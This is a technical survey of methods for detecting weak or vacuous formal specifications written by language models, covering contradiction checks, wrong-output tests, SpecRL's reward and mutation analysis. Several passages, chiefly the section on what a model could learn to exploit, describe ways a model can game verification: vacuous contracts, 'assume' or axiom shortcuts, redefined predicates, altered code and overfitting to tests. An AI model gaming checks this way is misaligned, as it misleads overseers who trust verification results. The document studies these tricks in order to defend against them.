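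The study gave each function to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in three forms: with a plain-language description of the intended behaviour, with a formal contract, and with a fuller contract that included the extra conditions needed for verification. Of the 2,727 outputs, 91.0% left the behaviour of the code unchanged and 92% had contracts at least as strong as the intended ones, but only 31.4% passed verification. Gemini had the highest verification rate, at 39.7%.

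The gap between those figures shows that the models usually understood what a function should do but could not write the proof. Of the 1,652 errors in a sample of failed outputs, 71% were logically acceptable proof steps that did not give the verifier enough to continue, for example because an instruction to unfold a definition was missing. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and only 6% were mistakes in logic. Functions with loops were verified 11.4% of the time and concurrent ones 12.3%, compared with 51.2% for simpler functions that handle memory.

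The researchers found 116 weakened contracts, and 114 of them came from tasks where the models had to write contracts from plain language. That is about one in eight of the outputs for those tasks. The count is approximate because the two people judging the contracts agreed only fairly well. It is also the most worrying number in the study, because a verifier cannot catch these errors.

The 31.4% is a poor guide to what current systems can do. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, each had one attempt, and the study used no repair loop. VeriFast can also fill in simple ownership steps automatically, and Fan and colleagues found that this feature would fix 39.4% of the errors of that type.

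Other failures occur because most systems have the model write clauses using only the verifier's basic language, in which some behaviour is hard to state. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that adds up the decimal digits of a number. Their solution defines a second function, the digit sum, used only in the specification. The digit sum of 0 is 0, and the digit sum of any larger number is its last digit plus the digit sum of the rest. The postcondition requires the program's result to equal the digit sum of the input. The invariant is that the total so far plus the digit sum of what remains equals the digit sum of the original number. For 352, these two terms are 0 and 10 when the loop starts, and 2 and 8 after one pass.

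On the 49 programs, letting models define such functions, along with lemmas and axioms, raised the average number verified from 31.8 to 37.0 when repair deleted failed clauses, and from 37.4 to 39.4 when the model rewrote them. With rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro verified 47 programs with or without these additions, so the increase came from weaker models. The study did not measure how much wrong behaviour the resulting contracts rule out.

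Axioms are particularly risky because the verifier accepts them without proof, whereas it has to prove a lemma before using it. Suppose a model writes axioms for a function that counts digits: the count for 0 is 0, and the count for any n is one more than the count for n with its last digit removed. The model did not limit the second rule to numbers above zero. For n = 0, that rule makes the count one more than itself, a contradiction that lets the verifier prove any postcondition for any program.

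## Checking for empty and trivial specifications

Any program meets a specification whose axioms contradict each other, like the digit-counting ones, or one that has no postcondition. A tool can detect many such cases without tests, a reference specification, or any information about what the program is for. These checks therefore take the least effort and usually come first.

### Missing postconditions

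The simplest check is whether the contract has a postcondition. Misu and colleagues applied it to 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Six language models and two older tools had written them in JML, a specification language for Java. Of these specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and 1,888 of those were the original method with no annotations. The share without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompts. It was about a third for SpecGen and AutoSpec, but only 2.6% for the prompts that come with FormalBench, a benchmark for writing specifications.

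A missing postcondition is not always a mistake. Dafny's developers (2023) give the example of a binary search with no postcondition. The verifier proves little more than that the code never reads outside the array, which is enough for someone who only wants to rule out crashes, as in the proofs about 123 open-source libraries. But the proof would still succeed if either return statement returned a different number. Dafny can list the statements that a proof did not use. Here the list includes both return statements, so the author can see that the contract does not constrain the returned value.

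### Contradictory assumptions

A contract is also vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition. To test for this, one asks the verifier to prove something false. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, give an example in C, which looks like this in Dafny:

```dafny
method F(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x < 0
  requires x > 0
  ensures r == 42
{
  assert false;  // the proof of this line should fail
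  r := x;
}
```

The method returns x, and nothing makes x equal 42. But the precondition permits no inputs, since no number is both negative and positive, so the postcondition can never fail. Normally a verifier cannot prove `assert false`. If it can, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or no execution reaches it.

Frama-C proves the C version of this function without a warning. With the option `-wp-smoke-tests`, it inserts such assertions itself and warns when it can prove one. A failed proof in a caller would also expose the problem, but the outermost function has no caller.

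Contradictions can also arise in the middle of a program. Dafny's developers describe an unimplemented search method whose contract guarantees that it returns an index strictly between `start` and `end`. If a caller passes 0 and 1, no such index exists, but the verifier still assumes the guarantee holds and can then prove a false assertion after the call. Frama-C therefore also places its tests after calls, in branches and in loops.

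A warning from such a test is more informative than the absence of one, because the prover may miss a contradiction. Blanchard and colleagues compare the method to testing for this reason. Some warnings are harmless, however, such as those about defensive code that the author knows can never run.

Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs by exploring every execution up to a certain length, reports unreachable assertions separately. In an example from Kani's *Verification results*, x is 5 and y is 7, and an assertion is in a branch that runs only if x > y. Kani marks the assertion UNREACHABLE instead of SUCCESS. Unreachable checks don't make verification fail, so a pipeline that reads only the final verdict will miss them. A sample summary in the documentation reports success with 41 of 786 checks unreachable. Users can also check whether any execution satisfies a given condition with the `kani::cover`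 macro. Kani's developers (2023) suggest this for users who wonder whether a successful proof was vacuous.

*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) automates the check for contracts that a model writes. Its system, KaPilot, generates Kani contracts for unsafe Rust code, which bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks. Kani accepts a contract with the precondition `false` because no execution reaches the postcondition. So once a contract verifies, KaPilot adds a postcondition that is always false and runs Kani again. The second run should fail. If it succeeds, no permitted input reaches the end of the function, and the contract is vacuous.

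A contract passes this check if it permits at least one input, so it can pass and still be poor. With GPT-5, KaPilot produced verified specifications for 48 of 54 functions from Rust's standard library. Two reviewers judged 31 of them at least as good as the expert-written ones. The other 17 fell short in the precondition, the postcondition or both.

Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` flag can detect contradictory assumptions without inserted assertions. Dafny's solver proves a goal by assuming its negation and deriving a contradiction, and it can report which statements it used. If the negated goal is not among them, the assumptions it did use contradict each other and would prove any goal. The check can miss some contradictions because the solver may list the negated goal even when the proof did not need it.

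Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, tried this analysis on four Dafny codebases, including Amazon's encryption library. Total verification time rose by 20–73%, mostly because of a few very hard proofs, and the median proof took at most 6% longer. On one project, the analysis gave 78 warnings, while inserting `assert false` throughout gave 2,897, too many to sort through. The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny itself adds to every program, which caused 69 warnings in one codebase. Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

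Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use a similar idea for mathematics in Lean. They replace the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the statement, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. They introduced the check after a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed a review in which one model translated the Lean statement back into English and another judged the translation faithful to the source. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the hypotheses could not both be true.

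### Postconditions that are always true

A contract can have a satisfiable precondition and still require nothing of the output, as with `ensures true` or `ensures r == r`. Other cases are harder to spot, such as `ensures r >= 0` when the function returns an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. One can detect these postconditions by removing the precondition and the function body, letting the output be any value of its type, and using the verifier to try to prove the postcondition. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition excludes nothing.

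Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a check for trivial specifications of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The tool ignores the conditions leading up to an assertion and tests whether the assertion holds anyway, as `x < 2 || x >= 2` does. It also checks the parts of an implication separately. For an unsigned x, it flags "if x < 5 then x ≥ 0", because x ≥ 0 is true whether or not x < 5. The specification's author may have meant x to be signed.

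Trivially true postconditions can be rare even when weak ones are common. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny. Three of the specifications were `ensures true`, and one required a value to equal itself. Another 60 were weak, and many of these verified but required less than the reference. A triviality check would have caught the first four but missed the 60 weak ones.

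A slightly stronger check is to try programs that do no work. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 250 competitive-programming problems with Dafny specifications, using placeholder programs and programs altered to return a constant or an empty value. Dafny rejected all of the placeholders, and all of the altered programs in the 234 cases where that test could run. This check would catch the sorting contract that accepts an empty list, but it is unlikely to catch subtler gaps. For example, one draft specification used a sequence to represent a set of chosen objects but allowed the same object to appear twice. Breen and colleagues also had a model compare every specification with its problem statement, and the model flagged 14 of the 250 for correction.

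### Proofs that rest on unproved statements

Dafny lets an author skip a proof in several ways. An `assume` statement makes the verifier take a condition as true, `{:axiom}` does the same for a whole contract, `{:verify false}` turns off verification for part of a program, and `{:extern}` marks code that someone is supposed to have checked elsewhere. These features are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a single `assume false` makes every later goal provable. Tomb and Joshi found 17 warnings caused by direct uses of `assume false` to avoid difficult proofs in two of their codebases.

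A text search finds all of these constructs. AxDafny, Breen and colleagues' system for writing verified programs, rejects any file that contains one. It also checks that every precondition and postcondition from the original file is still there. A model could get around both checks by leaving the contract's text unchanged and redefining one of the predicates it uses to always be true, so AxDafny has a second model check the file for such tricks.

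Comparing the code with the original is just as easy. In the study by Misu and colleagues, the model had changed the code accompanying 840 of the verified specifications, so the verifier had checked a different program.

### What a 99.1% verification rate measured

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how misleading a high verification rate can be. They reproduced a pipeline from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025), in which a model asked for Python code first writes the program in Dafny. Dafny then verifies the program and compiles it to Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and took ten samples for each problem in three sets of Python tasks.

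They then applied a check designed for pipelines that keep the specification and the implementation in separate files. A method passes if at least one of its `ensures` clauses names a predicate or function defined in the specification. The check only parses the files, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
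| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples that pass the check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The paper also gives 10.6% for LiveCodeBench, a figure that leaves out 26 samples that later failed to compile or run.

So for almost 95% of the accepted HumanEval samples, Dafny had proved properties such as termination but nothing about whether the answer was right. Most of the programs were right, but at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted samples failed the stricter tests of HumanEval+, since 1,270 of all 1,640 samples passed them.

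The main caveat is that the model was not prompted to write postconditions. The prompt's worked example, copied from Li and colleagues, shows a method with no postcondition, followed by a `Main` method that turns the user's test cases into `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The model may have omitted postconditions because it followed the example. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the pipeline, but they did not test whether a different prompt would change the result. It might well, because Li and colleagues also describe a contract that determines the answer completely by requiring the result to equal a recursive definition of the requested sequence.

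The check also rejects meaningful contracts written inline. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` specifies the result exactly, but it fails because it uses no named predicate or function. The 1.9% therefore partly measures whether the model followed a convention nobody had asked it to follow. The 5.3% is better evidence that the specifications were empty.

On all three benchmarks, samples with a postcondition passed the tests less often than samples without one (80.2% versus 94.2% on HumanEval). The model may have written postconditions mostly for harder problems, so this doesn't show that writing them makes code worse.

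### When every contract passes the check

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline, VCG, which runs the check inside its repair loop. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check, though the team says this estimate still needs validation. All 18,008 verified components that VCG produced for the study pass the check.

A contract can pass this check and still be weak. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification defines a predicate `MaxCorrect` that requires only a non-negative result. A postcondition that names `MaxCorrect` passes the check, but a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] verifies against it.

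The team measured how often verified programs were wrong by running Rust code generated by VCG on hidden tests, counting only samples in which every component was verified. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 short tasks, 124 of 1,080 samples (11.48%) failed. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

A weak specification is only one possible cause of these failures. The model could also have misread the problem and written a strict specification that requires the wrong answer. The program could combine correct components incorrectly. There could be a bug in Dafny's translation to Rust or in the wrapper that passes test data to the program, or the tests could be wrong. The program could also be correct but run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues do not say how many failures each cause explains.

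The results for AxDafny suggest that resource limits deserve particular attention. Of the 127 verified programs it produced for the easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the original tests. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit running time, and compiling Dafny to Python makes programs slower. The absence of wrong answers is encouraging about the specifications, but a program that is stopped early may never reach a test it would have got wrong.

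Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification if the model happens to write a correct program, since that program passes every test. The failure rates of 11.48% and 14.82% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of weak specifications. Post2Exe checks specifications more directly, by testing the postcondition itself on outputs known to be wrong.

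## Testing a specification with wrong outputs

A contract can pass every check in the previous section and still permit wrong answers. A wrong-output test checks for this directly by pairing an input with an output that is wrong for that input. If the contract accepts the pair, a faulty program could return that output and still pass verification.

### From a contract to a score

SpecRL, the training method by Huang and colleagues, builds these tests for Dafny methods in four steps:

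1. It turns the contract into a predicate, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the contract accepts the pair.
2. A language model proposes inputs, including boundary cases and inputs that a precondition might exclude. SpecRL runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. The model proposes wrong outputs for each input, such as a number that is off by one. SpecRL handles only deterministic programs, so the program can never produce the altered pair.
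4. SpecRL evaluates the predicate on every altered pair. The score is the share of pairs that the contract rejects.

SpecRL's pipeline prompts for five inputs and three wrong outputs for each, then drops duplicates and tests that don't run. A model also looks for wrong outputs that the contract might still accept, and SpecRL adds tests for any the model finds.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the score with a method `Max`, which returns the largest element m of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. This postcondition describes it completely:

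```dafny
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
```

Suppose a model's first contract requires a non-empty array and guarantees only the middle clause, that m is at least every element. A better contract drops the precondition and adds the clause that m is an element. The complete one also covers the empty array. All three are true of the program, and they do as follows on four wrong-output tests:

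| Input | Right output | Wrong output | At least every element, non-empty arrays only | Adds "is an element", drops the precondition | Adds the empty array |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
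| **Score** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** |

The first contract accepts 99 for the empty array because its precondition excludes that input. Dropping the precondition alone doesn't change the score, because an empty array has no elements for m to be smaller than. But no clause about the empty array has any effect while the precondition remains.

A contract's score depends on which of the infinitely many wrong outputs are in the tests, so a score of 3/4 does not mean that the contract excludes three quarters of all wrong behaviour. If the tests used 2 instead of 100 as a wrong output, the first contract would score 2/4 without being any better. Scores can therefore rank contracts on the same tests, but scores from different sets of tests are not comparable.

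### Deciding a test by proof

Lahiri's 2024 paper used tests of this kind to evaluate Dafny contracts written by models, but used the verifier to decide each test. The verifier assumes the input, sets the output to the wrong value, and tries to prove that the contract is false for that pair. This works even for contracts that a computer cannot run, but it is slower. Huang and colleagues found that, on ten programs, running the predicates took about one second per program, while the verifier took almost eight.

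In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026), Nik Swamy and Lahiri describe a later variant that doesn't require anyone to choose wrong outputs. A test calls a function on a particular input and asks the verifier to prove what the result is, using only the function's contract. The failed assertion about `Abs(3)` in the Dafny tutorial is such a test. For a sorting function, a test might assert that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. If the contract allows extra elements, [1, 2, 3, 10] is also permitted and the proof fails. One successful proof rules out every wrong output for that input, but gives no information about other inputs. Swamy and Lahiri used these tests to find and repair gaps in specifications that agents had written for the algorithms in a standard textbook.

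### Benchmarks with wrong outputs

VERINA, the Lean benchmark by Ye and colleagues, has both right and wrong test cases for each task, with medians of 5 and 12 respectively. One task is to remove the element at index k from an array. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs are [1, 2, 4], which is too short; [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an element before the index; and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes one after it. Each violates a different clause of the reference postcondition, so a postcondition that lacks one of these clauses will probably accept the corresponding output.

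Other cases check whether the precondition admits the last valid index, k = 4, and excludes k = 5. To grade a model's specification, VERINA first uses a prover to try to determine how it relates to the reference. It runs the tests only if the prover fails, and if the specification passes them, it reports that the property "might hold".

Post2Exe, part of the competitive-programming benchmark *VeriContest* (2026), applies the method to Verus by converting postconditions into code that can run on wrong outputs. During the benchmark's construction, it was able to check 854 of 1,006 postconditions and found 60 of those 854 incomplete. Two reviewers examined the other 152 by hand and found 13 more. They initially agreed on 131 of the 152, and 10 of the 13 emerged only when they discussed their disagreements, so a single expert reading a contract can easily miss a gap. The benchmark tests specifications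 written by models in a similar way, mainly by running them on a set of correct cases and a set of altered cases, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, studied whether models can write complete preconditions and postconditions from plain-language descriptions. Their 40 tasks are reworked HumanEval problems, which makes the models less likely to have seen the answers in training. The models write each condition as a Python function, so it can always be run.

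The team wrote 603 postcondition tests by hand, enough to execute every branch of the reference programs, and then generated 1,662 more. To get wrong outputs, they ran faulty copies of each program and kept the outputs that the reference postcondition rejected. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed all the handwritten tests, 32 (9.6%) failed at least one generated test. Executing every branch is a common standard for testing a program, but tests that meet it can still miss errors in a postcondition, because a postcondition can be wrong about outputs that the correct program never produces.

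### Generating wrong outputs at random

Property-based testing, which Maaz and colleagues' agent used to find bugs in Python packages, can also reveal gaps in a specification. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, which writes specifications, programs and proofs in Lean and uses property-based testing to check the specifications. For each input with a known right output, LeetProof checks that the precondition admits the input and that the postcondition accepts the right output and no other. For the last check, it generates many other outputs and looks for one that the postcondition accepts.

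Feng and Ilya Sergey explain the method in a blog post, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026). Their first example is a sorting contract that requires the output to be sorted and to contain every element of the input, but does not forbid extra elements. For an empty input, the generator soon produces the output [0], which the contract accepts.

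Random outputs work poorly when the contract requires a particular structure. One task in the CLEVER benchmark is to write a number in binary with "db" at each end, so 32 becomes "db100000db". A random generator would almost never produce a string of that form. LeetProof therefore also makes small changes to the correct output. It flips a Boolean, adds a small amount to a number, or changes, inserts or deletes an element of a list or string.

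With this method, the generator found that the CLEVER contract accepts "db/db" as well as "db0db" for the number 0. The contract converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, so the result should be −1, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, and the slash counts as a 0. A person reading the contract could easily overlook this because the subtraction looks correct.

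Another incomplete postcondition is in a VERINA task that asks for the last position of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. The postcondition accepts −2 for any input, as the contract for `find_first` did. It also accepts 0 when the array is empty and the value sought is 0, because Lean returns a default of 0 when the postcondition looks up a position outside the array. Adding the range constraint that `find_first` lacked rules out both wrong outputs.

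Feng and Sergey tested 188 specifications from VERINA and 104 from CLEVER, all written or curated by people as reference answers. The method flagged 13 from VERINA and 18 from CLEVER, about 10% of the total. Of the CLEVER findings, 16 were weak postconditions, one was a bug in a reference program, and one was a specification that was possibly wrong in some other way. Ye and colleagues had at least two people review each VERINA task, and their reference specifications rejected all of VERINA's own wrong outputs, so the gaps in VERINA remained despite fairly careful checking. The benchmark teams acknowledged nearly all of the findings.

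Feng and colleagues needed only nine minutes of testing on a laptop to find the 13 problems in VERINA. Using an AI prover to compare specifications took about eight hours and helped them find three more.

### How well models do

In 2025, the best model on VERINA was OpenAI's o3. Ye and colleagues report that it wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of tasks in one attempt. In 2026, LeetProof, using GPT-5.2, wrote specifications for 188 of the tasks, and 150 of these (80%) were logically equivalent to the reference. Feng and colleagues judged another 33 to be correct or defensible, for example because the reference itself was faulty, which brings the accuracy to about 97%. The comparison with o3 is loose, because LeetProof revises its drafts and the 97% depends on Feng and colleagues' own judgement.

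The remaining five specifications were all too strict. In two cases the model had added a requirement that was not in the task, such as a tie-breaking rule, so that only one output would be correct. The other three were wrong in edge cases. LeetProof's tests did not expose these errors because the model had also written the test cases, which happened to satisfy the mistaken requirements.

In the study by Prasetya and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of 24 models, and roughly 300 of its 400 postconditions passed every test. No model solved one task, which asks for the string with the longest "stutter" (a run of the same letter). Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of its tests but counted "11" as a stutter, although the description mentions only letters.

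Scores are much lower when models have to annotate long programs and the result must pass a verifier. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 eight attempts at each of 232 Dafny programs, which average 227 lines. The model produced a version that passed the verifier for 22.8% of the programs, and its contracts rejected 26.3% of the wrong outputs. Proofs remain harder than specifications for these models. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 completed the Verus proof for only 13.95% of problems when given both the code and the specification. Current models are more capable than these, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on current performance.

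### Using the score as a training reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so the model learns to write weak contracts if the examples contain them. SpecRL trains such a model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of the annotations for a program, SpecRL scores each one, and training makes versions with above-average scores more likely.

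The reward has four parts. A version gets 0.05 if it contains a usable Dafny file, another 0.15 if the file compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. If the file verifies, the wrong-output tests add up to 0.50, in proportion to the share of tests that the contract rejects. In the `Max` example, the three contracts would get 0.625, 0.875 and 1.

A reward based on a reference specification is less informative. *Re:Form*, which supplied the fine-tuned models, gives credit when a prover can show that the new specification is at least as strong as the reference. Huang and colleagues compare the two rewards on a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns whether it found one. The reference requires a matching item to exist if the method returns true, but allows the method to return false at any time, so it rejects only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained on the reference-based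 reward added that the method must return true if the first item matches. This made its specification stronger than the reference, which was enough for full credit, but the specification rejects only 5 of the 8. The specification from SpecRL's model requires the method to return true if an item at any position matches, and it rejects all 8.

On the 232 long programs, which were not in the training data, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had these results with eight attempts per program:

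| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.21% | 21.35% | 6.47% |
| Plus reference-based reward | 14.22% | 19.98% | 7.76% |
| Plus wrong-output reward (SpecRL) | 16.81% | 27.00% | 9.05% |

The gains over fine-tuning reported in the paper's abstract, 50% and 26%, are relative. In absolute terms, both verification and rejection rose by a little under six percentage points. That is still a good result for a small model, which rejected slightly more wrong outputs than GPT-5.1 but did not exceed it on verification. The 58,256 tests cost only about $250 in model fees.

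Better contracts probably also explain some of the gain in verification, since a stronger contract for one method can make the proofs of its callers succeed.

### What a model could learn to exploit

A contract that accepts no outputs rejects every wrong one. SpecRL avoids rewarding such a contract by counting the tests only after verification succeeds, which it can't if the contract is false for the program. Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification when training a smaller model. Training then raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 29.4%, a higher share than with the full reward, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning. The rejection rates therefore seem to include contracts that Dafny could not prove, and some of those may reject correct outputs too.

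A model can also exploit the reward for verification. A vacuous contract that verifies would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for contracts with `ensures true` or `requires false`, for code that contains `assume`, or for changes to the program. These rules miss postconditions that are always true, such as `r == r`, and other ways to skip a Dafny proof, such as `{:axiom}`. A training system needs to block all of these, because a model that tries many variations is likely to find any that remain.

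With those loopholes closed, a model could still learn the gaps in the tests. Consider this contract for `Max`:

```dafny
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..] && m >= a[a.Length - 1]
ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
```

This contract requires the returned maximum, m, to be an element of the list and at least as large as the last element. The program satisfies it, and it scores 4/4 on the tests because it rejects 3 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], where the last element is 5. But it accepts 2 as the maximum of [9, 2]. Training on these four tests would not favour the complete contract over this one, and might favour this one if it were easier to prove.

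A model could also add clauses that apply only to the tested inputs, such as "if the array is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the result is 5". The tests for each program stay fixed throughout training, so the reward for such a clause would be consistent. But the model does not see the tests, so it would have to discover the inputs by trial and error. Memorised inputs would also be of little use on the 232 programs outside the training data, so they can't explain the gains there.

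A more realistic possibility is that the model learned which errors the test generator tends to produce. The same pipeline made the tests for training and evaluation, so such a model would score well on both. The comparison with reference specifications doesn't rely on those tests, and results on it also improved. This suggests that the contracts did get stronger, although even SpecRL's model matched or exceeded the reference on fewer than one program in ten.

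The risk is greater when the model can study the grader. In Agarwal and colleagues' environment, an agent can run its specification on sample tests any number of times, read detailed feedback, and inspect the evaluator's source code. This access is meant to make failures reflect the difficulty of the task instead of unfamiliarity with Verus. It would be risky in training if the reward came from tests the agent could see.

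Another way to get a perfect score is to copy the program into the contract as a recursive function and require the result to equal that function's output. Such a contract rejects every output that differs from the program's, but it repeats any bug in the program and gives a reader little information beyond the code. Feng and Sergey note that their tests cannot detect specifications that describe an algorithm instead of a result. They suggest restricting the language in which models write specifications.

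### Contracts and errors the tests do not reach

Some contracts cannot run, either because they include a clause about every integer, which would take forever to check one integer at a time, or because they use functions that exist only for proofs, which Dafny allows. Post2Exe could not convert 15% of VeriContest's postconditions. Hard problems make up 8.4% of the benchmark's LeetCode tasks but 16.4% of the LeetCode tasks it could not convert, so a score that leaves such contracts out covers an easier set of problems.

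Two methods partly solve this problem. Many clauses that seem unbounded concern positions in an array, and LeetProof can often prove that a variable must be a valid position in the array and then try every position. The other method is to decide the tests with a verifier, as in Lahiri's approach. This is practical in Dafny, but Feng and Sergey found it far too resource-intensive in Lean, where the resources that cover dozens of such tests in Dafny were enough for only three or four.

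Some tasks have several right answers, such as Lahiri's example of finding the elements that two arrays share. If a test treats every output except the observed one as wrong, a good contract for such a task loses points for accepting the other right answers. A model may then add an unnecessary rule to make the answer unique, as GPT-5.2 did in two of LeetProof's specifications. Feng and Sergey propose letting the user define which outputs count as equivalent. Prasetya and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an output as wrong only if a reference postcondition rejects it, but that requires a trustworthy reference.

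The most basic limit is that any set of tests is finite, so it can miss defects. Feng and Sergey tested 104 of the 161 specifications in CLEVER and flagged 18. A later audit by Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 arguably wrong. Since only 57 had not been tested, those 80 must include at least 23 that had been, more than the 18 flagged. Wrong outputs may not be able to reveal all of these defects, because a specification can also be too strict or describe the wrong task. VerusEval includes an experiment on which changes to a contract these tests miss.

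## Testing a specification with faulty programs

A wrong-output test depends on someone choosing a wrong output. A faulty program produces wrong outputs by itself, which is how Prasetya and colleagues got many of theirs. Mutation analysis checks the faulty program itself against the specification. Programmers first used it to judge test suites, and hardware engineers used it on specifications of circuits before it became common for software. It has four steps:

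1. A tool makes mutants of a correct program, each with a small change.
2. A verifier tries to prove each mutant against the unchanged specification. If the specification can run as ordinary code, one can instead run the mutant on test inputs and evaluate the postcondition on its outputs.
3. If the check fails, the specification has rejected the mutant, or "killed" it. If the check succeeds, the mutant has "survived".
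4. Someone examines the survivors. One that behaves wrongly reveals a gap in the specification.

Take a method that returns the larger of two numbers:

```dafny
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Here are five mutants, checked against this contract and against a version that also requires m to equal a or b:

| Change to the program | What the mutant returns | Contract above | With "m is a or b" added |
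|---|---|---|---|
| `a >= b` becomes `a <= b` | the smaller number | rejects | rejects |
| `a >= b` becomes `a == b` | always b | rejects | rejects |
| `m := b` becomes `m := a` | always a | rejects | rejects |
| `m := a` becomes `m := a + 1` | a number one too large when a ≥ b | accepts | rejects |
| `a >= b` becomes `a > b` | the larger number | accepts | accepts |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the specification rejects:

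mutation score = rejected / (rejected + surviving)

Mutants that don't compile, or on which the verifier times out, usually count in neither group. The first contract scores 3/5. The fourth mutant reveals a gap, and adding the clause makes the contract complete. The complete contract still scores only 4/5 because the last mutant is equivalent, since both branches return the same number when a and b are equal. Without that mutant, the two contracts score 3/4 and 4/4. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people often have to find them by hand.

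### Fixed operators

Most mutation tools work from a list of operators, which are rules for small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) compiled such a list for Dafny in *MutDafny*. They collected 147 operators from tools for six other languages, removed those that don't work in Dafny or always produce equivalent mutants, and merged the duplicates, which left 30. They derived ten more by reversing bug fixes from public Dafny projects. One of these replaces a variable with a different one of the same type, and another swaps two neighbouring statements.

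The team applied the 40 operators to 794 Dafny programs and got 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. Pooling all the mutants gives only 72%, because programs with more mutants tended to score lower.

Of the 30,459 survivors, 11,035 were in methods that had postconditions. The researchers inspected 284 of these, from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. Of the 284, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and the researchers could not tell whether another 50 were. The remaining 77 all came from five weak specifications. Language models had written four of the five programs with these specifications for an earlier study by Misu and colleagues.

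Three of the five had the same gap. One method returns the elements that two arrays share. Its contract requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but does not require every shared element to be returned, so an empty list always satisfies it. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result exposes this. Another contract, for inserting a value into a search tree, requires the result to be a valid tree but does not require it to contain the new value. Fixed operators are good at finding such omissions because many of these operators make a program do less than it should.

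An operator whose mutants often survive is not necessarily useful. One operator, which exchanges the bodies of different cases, produced 369 mutants. 364 of them survived, but none were among the 77 revealing survivors. Three operators that replace values, variables and comparisons produced 36 of the 77, mostly because they generate so many mutants.

### Faulty programs written by a language model

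Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues argued in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) that fixed mutation operators imitate real bugs poorly. These operators change a program in one or two places, whereas a person who gets a function wrong may have used a different kind of loop or library call throughout.

They therefore had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each of 164 Python problems and kept the ones that failed at least one test. Some problems yielded few failures, so they also asked for 200 solutions with a deliberate error. They then removed any mutant that failed exactly the same tests as another. This left between 4 and 233 mutants per problem, with a median of 55. None of them is equivalent to a correct program, because each gives a wrong output on at least one test.

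The postconditions in this study were Python assertions, so scoring them did not require a verifier. For a postcondition Q that holds for the correct program on every test, the score is

score(Q) = |{c ∈ M : Q(i, c(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |M|

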